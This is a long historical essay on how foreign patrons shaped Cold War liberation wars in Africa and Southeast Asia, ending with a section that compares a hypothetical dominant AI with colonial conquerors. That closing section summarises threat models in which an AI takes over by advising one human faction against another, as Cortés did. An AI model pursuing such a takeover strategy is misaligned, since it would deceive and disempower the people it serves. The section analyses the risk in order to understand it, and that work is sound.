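Because there are so few colonial wars to compare, some researchers study rebellions in general, with conflicting results. The Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016) reports an analysis of 89 cases, which found that outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success. *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* (2018), which uses data on two centuries of rebellions, summarises recent scholarship as finding that external support is one of the most significant predictors of a rebel victory.

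The sample may explain part of the difference. *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* also finds that a rebel group's chance of receiving foreign aid rose from about one in five to about four in five over those two centuries, so recent wars offer few unaided rebels for comparison, and those few may be unusual. Neither study directly tests whether aid brought independence sooner, because a movement can win after fifteen years in a colony that would otherwise have become independent after ten.

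Fearon and Laitin's *Civil War Termination* (2013) examined how 30 randomly chosen civil wars ended and found fairly strong support for the idea that wars commonly end when a change in foreign intervention suddenly alters the balance of strength. A change of leadership could have the same effect. Portugal's wars fit both findings, since the missiles of 1973 shifted the balance in Guinea-Bissau and the coup replaced the leaders in Lisbon. But steady foreign help to both sides may simply keep a war going.

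Patrons do not choose their clients at random, which is a problem for all such studies. In a hypothetical set of 100 revolts, 40 would succeed with or without outside support. A patron with good information backs 50 of the 100, including 30 of the future winners. Sixty per cent of the supported revolts then succeed, against 20 per cent of the others, even though the patron's weapons made no difference.

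Moscow sometimes backed movements that looked likely to win. It sent FRELIMO better weapons once the movement seemed to be making progress, and suspended aid to the MPLA when it was failing. But it also nearly doubled its military aid to the PAIGC after Cabral's murder, because Soviet commanders feared that the movement was in danger. Choosing likely winners makes support look more effective than it is, while rescuing clients in trouble makes it look less effective. For a statistical study, researchers would need to know why each shipment was sent, and archives rarely show that for more than a few cases.

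Diplomatic recognition raises the same difficulty. Coggins's *Friends in High Places* (2011) argues that international politics ultimately decides which aspiring states succeed, whereas earlier explanations looked only at conditions inside the territory. Her *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century* (2014) develops the argument and emphasises the role of the strongest states. Its data cover independence movements between 1931 and 2000, according to a University of Southern California description of the book. However, great powers may recognise a new state because it has already won, so a link between recognition and success does not prove that recognition caused the success.

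Guinea-Bissau had wide diplomatic support, but not from the most powerful Western states. The PAIGC declared independence on 24 September 1973, and more than forty governments, including the Soviet Union, quickly recognised the new state. In November the United Nations General Assembly welcomed its independence and condemned Portugal's continued presence. The United States did not recognise it until September 1974, after Portugal had agreed to its independence.

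## What did superpower rivalry cost the people it was meant to help?

Guinea-Bissau had one strong movement to take over when Portugal left. In the Congo in 1960 and in Angola in 1975, several leaders and armies competed for power, and foreign governments backed different sides.

### The Congo, 1960–61

In July 1960, Belgian troops were in the Congo, and Katanga, the province whose copper mines paid for much of the state, was breaking away. On 14 July, Lumumba and President Joseph Kasavubu cabled Khrushchev that they might have to ask for Soviet help if the West did not stop its aggression. They were mainly counting on the United Nations, whose first troops landed the next day.

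Khrushchev also hoped to use the UN force. Mazov writes in *USSR and the UN Military Operation in the Congo 1960—1964* that Khrushchev liked Nkrumah's idea that African states should run the operation, and that he lent civilian aircraft to fly Ghanaian soldiers to the capital, Léopoldville (now Kinshasa). But Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, would not let his troops end Katanga's secession by force, and on 6 August Moscow demanded a new UN command.

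Lumumba then decided to retake Katanga with his own army and asked Moscow for transport. He got about a dozen planes and a hundred lorries. In late August his soldiers first attacked South Kasai, another breakaway region, where they killed hundreds of Luba civilians and possibly many more. Soviet planes helped carry the troops for this campaign, which never reached Katanga.

The American response began before most of the planes had arrived. According to *Before Drones*, Larry Devlin, the CIA's station chief in Léopoldville, believed that removing Lumumba could keep the Soviet Union out of the Congo. On 26 August the CIA's director cabled Devlin that removing Lumumba was an urgent and prime objective. In September a CIA chemist brought Devlin poison for Lumumba, but Devlin never used it.

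Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba on 5 September. UN officials closed the airports, so troops loyal to Lumumba could not fly to the capital. They also shut the radio station, so he could not address the country. Nine days later Mobutu took power. Mazov treats the dismissal and Mobutu's takeover as two coups, both directly supported by UN troops. Khrushchev privately urged Nkrumah to put Ghana's UN contingent at Lumumba's disposal, but did not promise the Soviet military support that Ghana would have needed.

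Lumumba escaped from house arrest in late November, and Mobutu's soldiers caught him within days. On 17 January 1961 the authorities in Léopoldville, with encouragement from Belgian officials, flew him to his enemies in Katanga. Katangan soldiers shot him and two colleagues that night while Belgian officers looked on. Forty years later, a Belgian parliamentary inquiry concluded that members of Belgium's government bore moral responsibility for his death.

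When the news of Lumumba's death came out in February, Moscow demanded that the UN leave the Congo within a month and dismiss Hammarskjöld. Most member states refused. Lumumba's followers still held the east under Antoine Gizenga, and the Soviet Union sent them money but would not risk delivering weapons through a blockade. The UN mission stayed until 1964. It had nearly 20,000 troops at its peak, and Washington provided much of its money. Dorn (2014), in *Peacekeepers in Combat*, calls it the largest and most expensive peacekeeping operation of the Cold War.

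Lumumba's appeal to Khrushchev brought him little protection and helped persuade Washington to get rid of him. But Belgian troops had intervened and Katanga had seceded before he made it, so he would have had powerful enemies even if the Soviets had never sent planes. Namikas, in *Battleground Africa*, finds that both superpowers wanted to avoid a major confrontation but misunderstood each other's goals and were afraid of looking weak.

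Iandolo's *Imbalance of power* confirms that Khrushchev's threats to send troops were empty. Soviet leaders learned to prefer clients whose politics they trusted and to build forces that could reach those clients.

Fighting continued after Lumumba's death, and in 1964 his followers started a new rebellion in the east. According to Gleijeses's *Havana's Policy in Africa, 1959-76*, the American government raised an army of more than 1,000 white mercenaries to save Mobutu's allies. Moscow supplied weapons for 18,000 rebels through friendly African states, but only after Western forces had intervened directly. The Cuban revolutionary Che Guevara arrived with about 120 men in April 1965, when the rebels were already beaten, and left in November. Mobutu took power that month and ruled the country, which he renamed Zaire, until 1997. Grey Dynamics' *The Congo Crisis and Foreign Intervention* puts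 the death toll at more than 100,000, which can only be a rough estimate.

### Three movements in Angola

When Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, three Angolan movements hoped to inherit the colony:

| Movement | Leader | Strongest support | Foreign backers in 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLA | Agostinho Neto | Luanda, the capital, and its hinterland | Soviet Union, Cuba, Yugoslavia, Eastern Europe |
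| FNLA | Holden Roberto | The north | Zaire, China, United States, South Africa |
| UNITA | Jonas Savimbi | The central highlands | South Africa, United States, Zambia |

The MPLA had just lost its Soviet aid because of its quarrels, and Neto spent most of 1974 trying to get it back. Soviet officials wanted him to first make peace with Daniel Chipenda, the leader of a rebel faction. They changed their minds after Chipenda moved to Zaire and allied himself with the FNLA. In December Neto also told a Soviet ambassador that he had a secret agreement with Portugal's Armed Forces Movement to keep the FNLA out of power. Telepneva finds that this claim helped him, because Moscow saw Portugal's new rulers as partners.

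In January 1975 Portugal and Angola's three independence movements signed the Alvor Agreement, under which they would govern together, hold elections in October and declare independence on 11 November. The agreement created a joint army but did not limit how many soldiers each movement could keep outside it. Each continued to bring in armed men, and by July the MPLA had driven the FNLA out of Luanda.

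### Who escalated first?

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| From mid-1974 | Zaire builds up the FNLA's army with the help of Chinese instructors |
| 22 January 1975 | The United States approves $300,000 for the FNLA |
| 30 January | The Soviet Union tells the MPLA that it will send free weapons |
| 18 March | The first Soviet weapons reach Luanda |
| 14 July | South Africa approves 20 million rand in arms and supplies for the FNLA and UNITA |
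| 18 July | The United States starts a covert arms programme, at first with $14 million |
| August–September | South African troops occupy a dam inside Angola. Cuba sends the MPLA about 480 instructors. Zairean battalions join the FNLA |
| 14 October | South Africa invades with a column of about 1,000 men |
| 4 November | Cuba begins to send regular troops |

China and Zaire escalated first. The two superpowers' decisions in January were not responses to each other. Since early December, Soviet diplomats had been arranging a delivery route through Congo-Brazzaville, the former French colony next to Zaire, while Washington had paid Angola little attention.

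Soviet officials believed they were facing an American plan. In June 1975 Petr Manchkha, head of the Africa section in Moscow's International Department, told colleagues that Angola was part of an "international imperialist conspiracy". He feared a repeat of what had happened in the Congo, "when all of ours will be beaten". The United States did not start arming the FNLA until the following month. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pushed for the operation partly because he thought a victory for a Soviet-backed movement would damage American prestige so soon after the fall of South Vietnam. Moscow's arms deliveries had thus helped bring about the intervention it feared. Robb (2024) adds in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year* that American domestic politics strongly influenced policy on Angola.

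*Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (Kornbluh, 2002) summarises Gleijeses's evidence that South Africa went into Angola before the Cubans, contrary to what President Ford's government maintained. The dates in Telepneva's Soviet sources agree with that evidence. Cuban instructors were in Angola before South Africa invaded in October, but South Africa had already promised its allies weapons in July.

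How far Washington encouraged the South Africans is less clear. Kissinger told Congress that the United States had neither known of their plans nor cooperated with them. But Gleijeses found evidence that the CIA helped the South Africans ferry arms, and one of Kissinger's own aides conceded that the government "certainly did not discourage" the invasion. South Africa also wanted to stop SWAPO from attacking Namibia from bases in Angola. Imperial & Global Forum's *Myth and Geopolitics from Below* (2017) argues that looking at the war from South Africa's side explains much of the later myth that America betrayed the country.

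The war turned in the MPLA's favour in November. On the 10th, Roberto sent his column towards Luanda along a narrow road through marshes, against the advice of his South African advisers. MPLA troops and about 120 Cubans drove it back with heavy artillery. The last Portuguese left the next day, and the MPLA declared independence. On 24 November, Cuban troops ambushed a South African column at Ebo, south of the capital, and inflicted heavy losses.

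The American covert programme in Angola grew to $31.7 million. Moscow sent hundreds of tons of heavy weapons, including rocket launchers, tanks and a few jet fighters, and Cuba's force eventually reached 30,000. South Africa's presence embarrassed its partners, and in early December 1975 the Chinese vice-premier, Deng Xiaoping, told Ford that it was the "primary problem". On 19 December Congress refused further money for the covert operation, and four days later South Africa decided to withdraw.

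### Did Cuba act on its own?

American officials saw the Cubans as Soviet proxies. Gleijeses, who worked in closed Cuban archives, argued that Fidel Castro decided on 4 November to send troops because South Africa had invaded, and did not tell Moscow in advance. By his account, the Soviets did not help with the deployment for the first two months.

The historian Odd Arne Westad gives Moscow a larger role. According to Telepneva's summary, he argues that Castro asked Brezhnev in August for transport and for staff officers to help plan operations, and that Cuban soldiers were fighting beside the MPLA before November. Westad also dates the Soviet airlift of Cuban troops to shortly after independence on 11 November.

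Telepneva's evidence mostly supports Gleijeses. The Soviet ambassador in Havana recorded telling Castro on 3 November that Moscow would recognise the MPLA as Angola's government. Two days later, Castro told him that Cuba was sending troops. A Soviet diplomat recalled that the heads of the KGB and the defence ministry drafted a letter to dissuade Castro, but the first soldiers had already left. Telepneva cites an American consul's report that Cubans were flying on Soviet-built Il-62 airliners in late December, which is later than Westad's date for the airlift but earlier than Gleijeses's date of 9 January.

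The Soviet records are important because they provide evidence for the date of Castro's decision that Cuban officials did not select. Those officials had decided which Cuban documents Gleijeses could copy. He insisted on photocopies and received more than 3,000 pages, about 80 of which had deletions.

The memoir of Oleg Nazhestkin, a KGB officer who reached Luanda on 2 November, fits this account less well. He recalled hearing from the Cuban mission the next day that a special forces battalion was already on its way. He may have misremembered the date by a day or two, but if he was right, some Soviet officials knew of the battalion before Castro told the ambassador. Most records of the two governments' discussions are still closed, including any from August, so it is premature to call Telepneva's account of Soviet and Cuban cooperation definitive, as The Strategy Bridge, an American journal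 on military affairs, does.

Castro probably decided on his own to send troops to Angola, but he knew that Soviet recognition and weapons were coming. He seems to have calculated that Moscow would not refuse to help once they were there. In January 1976 the Soviet Union offered ten charter flights for Cuban troops and agreed to supply them with 35 million roubles' worth of weapons.

### Twenty-seven years of war

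After its defeat in 1976, UNITA kept fighting with South African support and, from 1986, American weapons. South Africa repeatedly invaded southern Angola. The Soviet Union kept about 1,000 military advisers in the country, and Cuban troops stayed until 1991. The war continued, with two interruptions in the 1990s, until government soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in 2002.

Nobody counted the dead in Angola's civil war, but most estimates lie between 500,000 and 1.5 million, in a country that had about seven million people at independence. The conflict researchers Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch estimate that only about 160,000 people died in battle. Hunger and disease killed most of the others, as fighting and landmines kept farmers from their fields and destroyed clinics. The totals differ partly because researchers have to guess how many of these people would have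 died in peacetime. By the end of the war, about four million Angolans had fled their homes.

### Patrons, local rivals and Portugal

The patrons' share of the blame is clearest in the size of the armies. In 1974 UNITA had only about 1,500 trained soldiers, and a Soviet intelligence officer reported that the MPLA had neither the weapons nor the money to reorganise its forces. Without foreign help they could have fought in the streets, but not with tanks and rocket launchers. Some officials were also indifferent to Angola's fate. In June 1975 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, suggested that "we might wish to encourage the disintegration of Angola". As late as October, Moscow wanted Nazhestkin to advise Neto to make peace with his rivals, but within days it dropped the idea and recognised the MPLA alone.

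Angola's liberation movements were enemies long before the superpowers took much interest. UNITA helped the Portuguese army attack the MPLA in 1972. In *Independence, Intervention, and Internationalism*, Sobers (2019) argues that the conflict was not merely a proxy war and that Angolans deliberately internationalised it. The MPLA's Neto, for example, told a Cuban envoy in August 1975 that he wanted to make Angola a "vital issue" in the struggle between imperialism and socialism. Zaire's Mobutu, who wanted a friendly neighbour and Angola's oil-rich Cabinda enclave, accused the Americans of plotting against him and expelled their ambassador in June 1975 to press them to do more for the FNLA's Roberto.

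Portugal had also left Angolans with almost no experience of settling disputes through politics. In 1953 only about 2 per cent of the people in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau had full citizenship rights. By the end of that decade, 8 per cent of Angola's school-age children were in formal education. Portugal had never let the three movements compete in an election, and in 1975 its army was too tired of war to keep the peace until one could take place.

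Some fighting over Luanda was likely even without Moscow and Washington, since Zaire and South Africa both had their own reasons to intervene. The superpowers and Cuba had a clearer effect on how destructive the war became and how long both sides could continue. They bear less of the blame for the war's last decade, when the government paid for weapons with oil and UNITA with diamonds. Still, foreign aid had built up the two armies that clashed after the 1992 election, in some of the deadliest fighting of the war.

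The MPLA's survival did benefit other peoples, though Angolans bore much of the hardship involved. Telepneva credits the Soviet and Cuban presence with helping to bring about the 1988 agreement that led to Namibia's independence.

### Debts, soldiers and ruling parties

Soviet support also left Mozambique in debt. Between 1975 and 1987 the country received about 1.18 billion roubles in Soviet credits, almost half of it for military equipment. It needed the weapons to fight RENAMO, a rebel army supported by South Africa, but they generated no income to repay the loans. President Machel came to resent that Moscow put the struggle against South Africa ahead of Mozambique's own defence and development.

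The Soviet Union equipped Guinea-Bissau's army and trained most of its officers. On 14 November 1980 João Bernardo Vieira, a former guerrilla commander, used soldiers to overthrow President Luís Cabral, the half-brother of the movement's murdered founder. The coup also ended the planned union with Cape Verde. Armies trained by France or Britain overthrew African governments too, so coups did not require Soviet training. But Moscow had deliberately built up armies, because after a series of African coups in the mid-1960s Soviet officials concluded that training and arming soldiers would probably win them more influence than development projects.

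FRELIMO's army gave it power in Mozambique without an election. In the summer of 1974 Portugal's foreign minister, Mário Soares, told Western diplomats that he did not want to hand over directly to FRELIMO because it lacked nationwide support. After meeting Machel in August, he decided that the alternative was more war and an even more hostile government later. FRELIMO has governed since independence and allowed no other parties until 1990. Tanzania and Zambia also became one-party states, without a liberation war, so weapons alone do not explain one-party rule. In Mozambique, however, they let one movement exclude its rivals before anyone had voted.

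## What happened when a patron left, changed sides or never came?

In 1961, Algeria's leaders feared that China would drop them for better relations with France. Eritrean fighters later lost their communist patrons in much the same way.

### Eritrea

Eritrea, on the Red Sea, was an Italian colony until the Second World War. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in 1952 as a self-governing territory, and Emperor Haile Selassie abolished its self-government in 1962. By then the Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) was fighting for independence. Haile Selassie was an American ally, which gave communist states a reason to help his enemies, and Cuba and China trained Eritrean fighters in the 1960s. China stopped after it established diplomatic relations with Ethiopia in 1970.

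Soldiers overthrew Ethiopia's emperor in 1974 and soon declared the country a socialist state. In 1977 Moscow took their side, even though this meant losing a naval base in Somalia, which had just invaded Ethiopia. Ethiopia had about ten times as many people as Eritrea. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), which had broken away from the Eritrean Liberation Front, was Marxist too, so Soviet officials could not justify the change by calling the Eritreans reactionaries. East Germany tried to mediate between the EPLF and the Ethiopian government but failed.

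At the end of 1977 the Eritreans held almost the whole territory except for a few besieged cities. After Ethiopia defeated Somalia with Soviet weapons and Cuban troops, it sent its army north. Human Rights Watch describes two offensives in 1978. The first mainly hit the ELF, which never recovered. In the second, the EPLF fought a large armoured force at Elabored for two days in November. The battle was inconclusive, but the EPLF had lost so many fighters that it gave up the town of Keren and withdrew to the mountains of Sahel, in the far north.

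The EPLF dug in there and held out for ten years. An encyclopedia article, *Eritrean People's Liberation Front*, puts Soviet military support for Ethiopia at more than $11 billion by the end of the war. The EPLF relied mostly on money from Eritreans abroad and on weapons taken from the Ethiopians, including Soviet tanks, so larger Soviet shipments to Ethiopia gave it more to capture. It also ran clinics and hospitals for civilians, which helped it keep recruiting.

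In 1988 the EPLF went back on the offensive, and in May 1991 it defeated the Ethiopian army near Asmara, the Eritrean capital. Foreign Policy In Focus writes that it won "with almost no outside help". That is fair for weapons, but refugees could shelter in Sudan and relief food could cross the border from there. Ethiopia was also losing its patron, the Soviet Union, which withdrew its help at the end of the 1980s, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Eritrean War of Independence*. This probably hastened the collapse of the Ethiopian army, but the EPLF had won its most important battle, at Afabet in March 1988, while Soviet weapons were still arriving. Eritreans voted for independence in 1993.

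### West New Guinea

The people of West New Guinea never had Moscow's help. When the Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in 1949, it kept this territory, the western half of a large island north of Australia. According to Omniatlas' *Australasia 1962*, the Dutch justified this by saying that the Papuan inhabitants did not want Indonesian rule. National prestige was also a motive. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, regarded the territory as the last piece of the colony his country had inherited, and Moscow agreed.

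Indonesia ordered Soviet weapons faster than it could train people to use them. According to American intelligence, in June 1962 it had four crews for its twelve submarines and ten for its 26 Tu-16 bombers. Sukarno did not want to wait, because the Dutch had begun to organise and arm the Papuans, and Indonesian leaders thought a long jungle war against the Papuans would be harder than a short war against the small Dutch navy.

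According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation Between N.S. Khrushchev and the Deputy First Minister* (1962), Khrushchev agreed on 8 May to supply Indonesia with personnel as well as arms. He told Subandrio, the Indonesian foreign minister, that he wanted mixed crews with as few Soviet citizens as possible, so that nobody could say the Soviet Union was running the war. But he accepted that Soviet specialists might have to "act themselves" as well as instruct.

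In *Het Nieuw-Guineaconflict in nieuw perspectief*, Ooms (2014) uses Dutch archives and the recollections of Soviet and Indonesian officers to reconstruct what followed. Soviet sailors in Indonesian uniforms manned six of the submarines. If war broke out, they were to sink enemy ships around New Guinea while an invasion fleet of 60 ships landed 12,000 men. The Dutch had seven warships in the area, including two submarines. Ooms is less sure about Soviet crews in the bombers. He also leaves open whether, as Soviet veterans say, one submarine was about to sink a Dutch frigate at Manokwari when it was ordered to turn back. A frigate was in port there, but an Indonesian submarine commander insisted that those waters were assigned to an Indonesian boat.

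The invasion never took place. On 15 August 1962, under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands agreed to give up the territory. Ooms thinks the Soviet crews contributed by making the invasion a real threat and by leading American officials, who had some warning of them, to push harder for a settlement. When the Dutch government gave way, its naval intelligence service had not warned it that Soviet sailors might take part. But Washington had been pressing for a deal before the crews arrived, because it also wanted good relations with Indonesia. The crews may have brought the agreement forward by months rather than caused it.

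Soviet support helped to end Dutch rule, but it did not give the Papuans self-government. The territory passed to the United Nations and then, in May 1963, to Indonesia, on condition that the Papuans could later choose whether to stay. In 1969 about a thousand Papuans, selected under Indonesian supervision, voted unanimously to remain, and the United Nations accepted the result. Papuan guerrillas have fought Indonesia ever since without a major arms supplier.

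Moscow did not keep Indonesia either. In 1965 and 1966 General Suharto pushed Sukarno aside, and the army and its allies killed at least half a million people in a campaign against the Indonesian Communist Party.

### East Timor

In December 1975, Suharto's Indonesia, which had close ties with the West, invaded East Timor, a small Portuguese colony that shared an island with Indonesian territory. FRETILIN, the colony's main independence party, had declared independence nine days earlier. Suharto portrayed the party as communist, and President Ford and Kissinger told him in Jakarta the day before the invasion that they would not object. South Vietnam had fallen that April, and fear of communism helped deprive the East Timorese of Western support, although no communist state was arming them.

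civilresistance.info's *East Timor* puts the number of people killed in the invasion at around 60,000. Over the whole occupation, hunger and violence killed at least 100,000, out of a population of well under a million. The Soviet Union supported East Timor in votes at the United Nations but did not send weapons. They would have been hard to deliver, because Indonesia controlled the sea and the only land border.

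Clinton Fernandes, a former Australian intelligence officer who studies the conflict, explains that Indonesia's control of East Timor rested on its military superiority, foreign support and its own determination to stay. The East Timorese had no friendly neighbour, no arms supplier and no liberated area where guerrillas could recover. They never overcame Indonesia's military superiority, but they won because foreign support for Indonesia weakened and then, during 1999, Indonesia lost its determination to stay.

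FRETILIN had been planning for this since 1987, when it put secret organising in the towns and work abroad ahead of guerrilla war. The Catholic Church gave the resistance some protection and a link to the outside world. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers shot into a crowd of mourners at a cemetery in Dili, the capital, and a foreign cameraman smuggled out film of it. Campaigners in Western countries could then show voters how Indonesia was using their governments' weapons. Portugal, the former ruler, kept raising the case at the United Nations, which had never recognised the annexation. The Papuans had no such advocate. The Netherlands had given up its claim in 1962, and most governments considered the matter settled by the 1969 vote.

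Jacobin's *East Timor’s Fight for Freedom Holds Lessons for Palestine* (2024) attributes the victory to this combination of armed resistance, civil resistance, diplomacy and a solidarity movement abroad. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and has an interest in what movements can achieve. Indonesia's own troubles explain the timing better. A financial crisis ruined its economy in 1997 and 1998, and Suharto fell. His successor, B. J. Habibie, needed foreign loans and thought East Timor was not worth the trouble. He offered a vote, and in August 1999 more than three-quarters of voters chose independence.

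Militias backed by the Indonesian army then burned much of the territory and killed more than a thousand people. The United States cut its military ties with Indonesia, lenders threatened to withhold money, and Habibie let in an Australian-led force. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. Pressure on Indonesia's own patrons had therefore taken the place of a patron for East Timor. It worked because Indonesia depended on them, but it took 24 years from the Indonesian invasion.

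### Namibia's place in a bargain over Angola

Soviet support for liberation movements ended between 1986 and 1991. Gorbachev wanted to save money and improve relations with Washington, and the war in Afghanistan had made foreign commitments unpopular. The first large result in Africa was an agreement on Angola and Namibia.

South Africa had ruled Namibia since the First World War. In 1978 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 435, a plan for elections and independence, but South Africa did not carry it out. From 1981 the American government tied the plan to a demand that Cuban troops leave Angola. African governments objected that this made Namibians wait for the war in Angola to end.

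Chester Crocker, the American official in charge, secured the deal he had sought after eight months of talks in 1988. In the agreement of 22 December, printed in the United Nations' *Question of Namibia* (1988), Angola, Cuba and South Africa asked for the UN plan to begin on 1 April 1989. South African forces would leave Namibia, and Cuban forces would leave Angola in stages, which UN observers would verify. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Signed for Cuban Pullout in Angola, Namibian Independence* (1988) puts the number of Cuban soldiers at 50,000. According to Country Studies' *Regional Accord*, they had to move away from the Namibian border by August 1989 and leave Angola by July 1991.

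Cuba could thus trade its departure for something its client wanted. SWAPO, the Namibian movement, did not sign the agreement, but it won the election and led Namibia to independence on 21 March 1990. The ANC did worse because it had to close its military camps in Angola. The settlement did not cover Angola's civil war, and the United States kept supporting UNITA.

Accounts differ on who forced whom to settle. *Post-1989 Cold War Diplomatic Shifts in Southern Africa* (Scarnecchia 2019) sets out the two main versions. Crocker argued that Soviet officials had been rethinking their policy since 1986 and had come to see Angola as a military disaster. Gleijeses credits Cuban military power, along with the threat of sanctions and black militants inside South Africa. South African leaders mostly favoured Crocker's version. Pik Botha, the foreign minister, told British diplomats in January 1990 that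 Gorbachev's leadership had made the breakthrough possible.

South Africa stopped an Angolan offensive at the Lomba River in October 1987 but then failed to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Castro sent reinforcements, and by mid-1988 a strong Cuban force was close to the Namibian border. Soviet impatience helps explain why Angola and Cuba were ready to negotiate, but the Cuban advance and the rising cost of the war are more convincing explanations of why South Africa gave up Namibia.

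### Why did de Klerk unban the ANC?

On 2 February 1990, South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the bans on the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the South African Communist Party. In his *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990), he gave several reasons for thinking this was safe. One was that events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe "weaken the capability" of organisations that had depended on support from there. He also said that the ANC's statements had become more peaceful and that the police could cope without the bans.

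De Klerk was speaking to white voters as well as to the ANC, so he had a reason to present his opponents as weakened. But he held to this explanation after he left office. In 2010 he told The Independent (*FW de Klerk*) that the fall of the Berlin Wall had made the Communist Party less of a threat. In *The road to 2 February 1990* (2020), he recalled that his government had feared a communist takeover because nearly all the ANC's leaders were SACP members. He described the collapse of Soviet communism as an opportunity and denied that the ANC or sanctions had forced him to act.

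If he was right, Soviet support had both helped the ANC and given the government a reason not to talk to it. The ANC became a more acceptable negotiating partner when the Soviet Union could no longer support it. Fear of communism had similarly delayed independence in British Guiana.

James Hamill, in *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)*, accepts some of this but puts more weight on sanctions and on the internal revolt that had made apartheid unworkable. Economic growth had fallen to 0.5 per cent by 1990, and getting round the oil embargo cost about $2 billion a year. The American sanctions law of 1986 had listed conditions such as the release of political prisoners and free political activity, and de Klerk's announcements came close to meeting them. De Klerk conceded in 2010 that sanctions had probably cost 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, and that without reform South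 Africa would soon have been completely isolated. This concession is hard to reconcile with his 2020 denial.

Hamill also doubts that the end of the Cold War favoured the government. South Africa could no longer offer itself to the West as an ally against communism, or blame Moscow for unrest at home. The ANC's armed struggle had never seriously threatened the state, but when de Klerk legalised the organisation, he moved the contest to elections, where it was strong.

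The dates support Hamill on the decision to negotiate. Nelson Mandela began formal meetings with government officials in May 1988, eighteen months before the Berlin Wall fell, and de Klerk wrote that both sides had accepted the need for talks by 1987. The Soviet collapse better explains why de Klerk went so far so suddenly. It probably brought the settlement forward, but only because sanctions and revolt had already made the old system too hard to maintain. A government under no such pressure might have used the ANC's weakness to destroy it.

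Moscow changed sides gradually. In late 1989 Vladimir Tikhomirov, a Soviet expert on South Africa, wrote that his colleagues no longer saw the ANC and the SACP as the only true representatives of South Africans. When he visited the country the next spring, ANC members warned him that they could not guarantee his safety. Scarnecchia also cites an American diplomat who expected Moscow to press the ANC to moderate its positions. But by July 1990 a senior Soviet official complained of "serious difficulties" in even communicating with the movement. Moscow had given up most of its influence along with its aid. Shubin, who had helped to organise that aid, regarded the change as a sell-out.

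The ANC could withstand the loss because it had other supporters. Scandinavian and African governments treated it almost as a government in exile, and by 1989 it had at least as many offices abroad as South Africa had embassies. It won the 1994 election with nearly 63 per cent of the vote.

### Civil wars after 1990

South Africa was an unusual case. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) examines how the end of the Cold War affected rebels in general. It sorts 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons each side used in the first year. In an irregular or guerrilla war, only the state has heavy weapons such as artillery and armour. In a conventional war, both sides have them. In what the paper calls a symmetric nonconventional war, neither side does, as when militias fight over a collapsed state.

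| Kind of war | Began 1944–90 | Share | Began 1991–2004 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 | 66% | 12 | 26% |
| Conventional | 28 | 28% | 22 | 48% |
| Symmetric nonconventional | 6 | 6% | 12 | 26% |
| All | 101 | 100% | 46 | 100% |

The fall in guerrilla war remained about as large when they allowed for national income, terrain and ethnic conflict. They attribute the fall to the loss of three things that had made Cold War guerrillas unusually strong: foreign weapons and training, belief in revolution, and a military doctrine that taught rebels to build a party and govern territory before attempting open battle. Many weak states lost their patrons at the same time. Some, particularly in Africa, became so feeble that even badly armed militias could challenge them.

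Part of the change came from twelve later wars in new states, such as those of the former Yugoslavia, where rival groups inherited pieces of an existing army. Ten of these wars were conventional. Excluding all twelve lowers the conventional share after 1990 from 48 to 35 per cent but raises the irregular share only to 29 per cent, so the decline of guerrilla war still appears without them. The effects of losing weapons and losing belief cannot be separated in these figures, because both losses came at once.

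Kalyvas and Balcells also followed ten guerrilla wars that were under way when the Cold War ended. The wars in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended in negotiated settlements. Those in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia continued in another form. Those in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia went on as before, and all three were Marxist revolts that had relied mainly on local resources. The largest Colombian group, the FARC, funded itself partly through the drug trade and kept fighting for another quarter of a century.

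## Would people under a dominant AI have an outside patron?

A dominant AI would be an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, with more power than all the humans and other systems that might oppose it. No such AI exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it "hard to be extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If a dominant AI appeared and treated people badly, they might look for outside help, as the Algerians did.

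### Who has compared AI with empire?

Published comparisons between AI takeover and European colonialism mostly concern how Europeans won their empires, not how they lost them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), the fullest early comparison, looks at three small Iberian forces of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with only a modest lead in technology and cunning might take over in a similar way, by advising one group of humans against another.

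Kokotajlo admits he is not a historian. Epidemics had weakened both the Aztecs and the Incas, but disease played no part in the third case, Portugal's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean.

The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru. The Aztecs and Incas still failed to play one group of Spaniards off against another for long. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues more hopefully that an AI faction might need human allies to strike before its rivals do, and might therefore attack too early and lose.

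The two essays also differ on what allies can expect. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, while according to the other essay they gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. Both are partly right, because Tlaxcala, Cortés's main ally, came under Spanish rule but kept special privileges for generations.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the division of Africa, which European states negotiated among themselves while largely ignoring the inhabitants. The paper uses this case to illustrate what a single AI might do, although the case better fits several AIs reaching a settlement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead applies the Aztec comparison to a country. If only one nation had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, it might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

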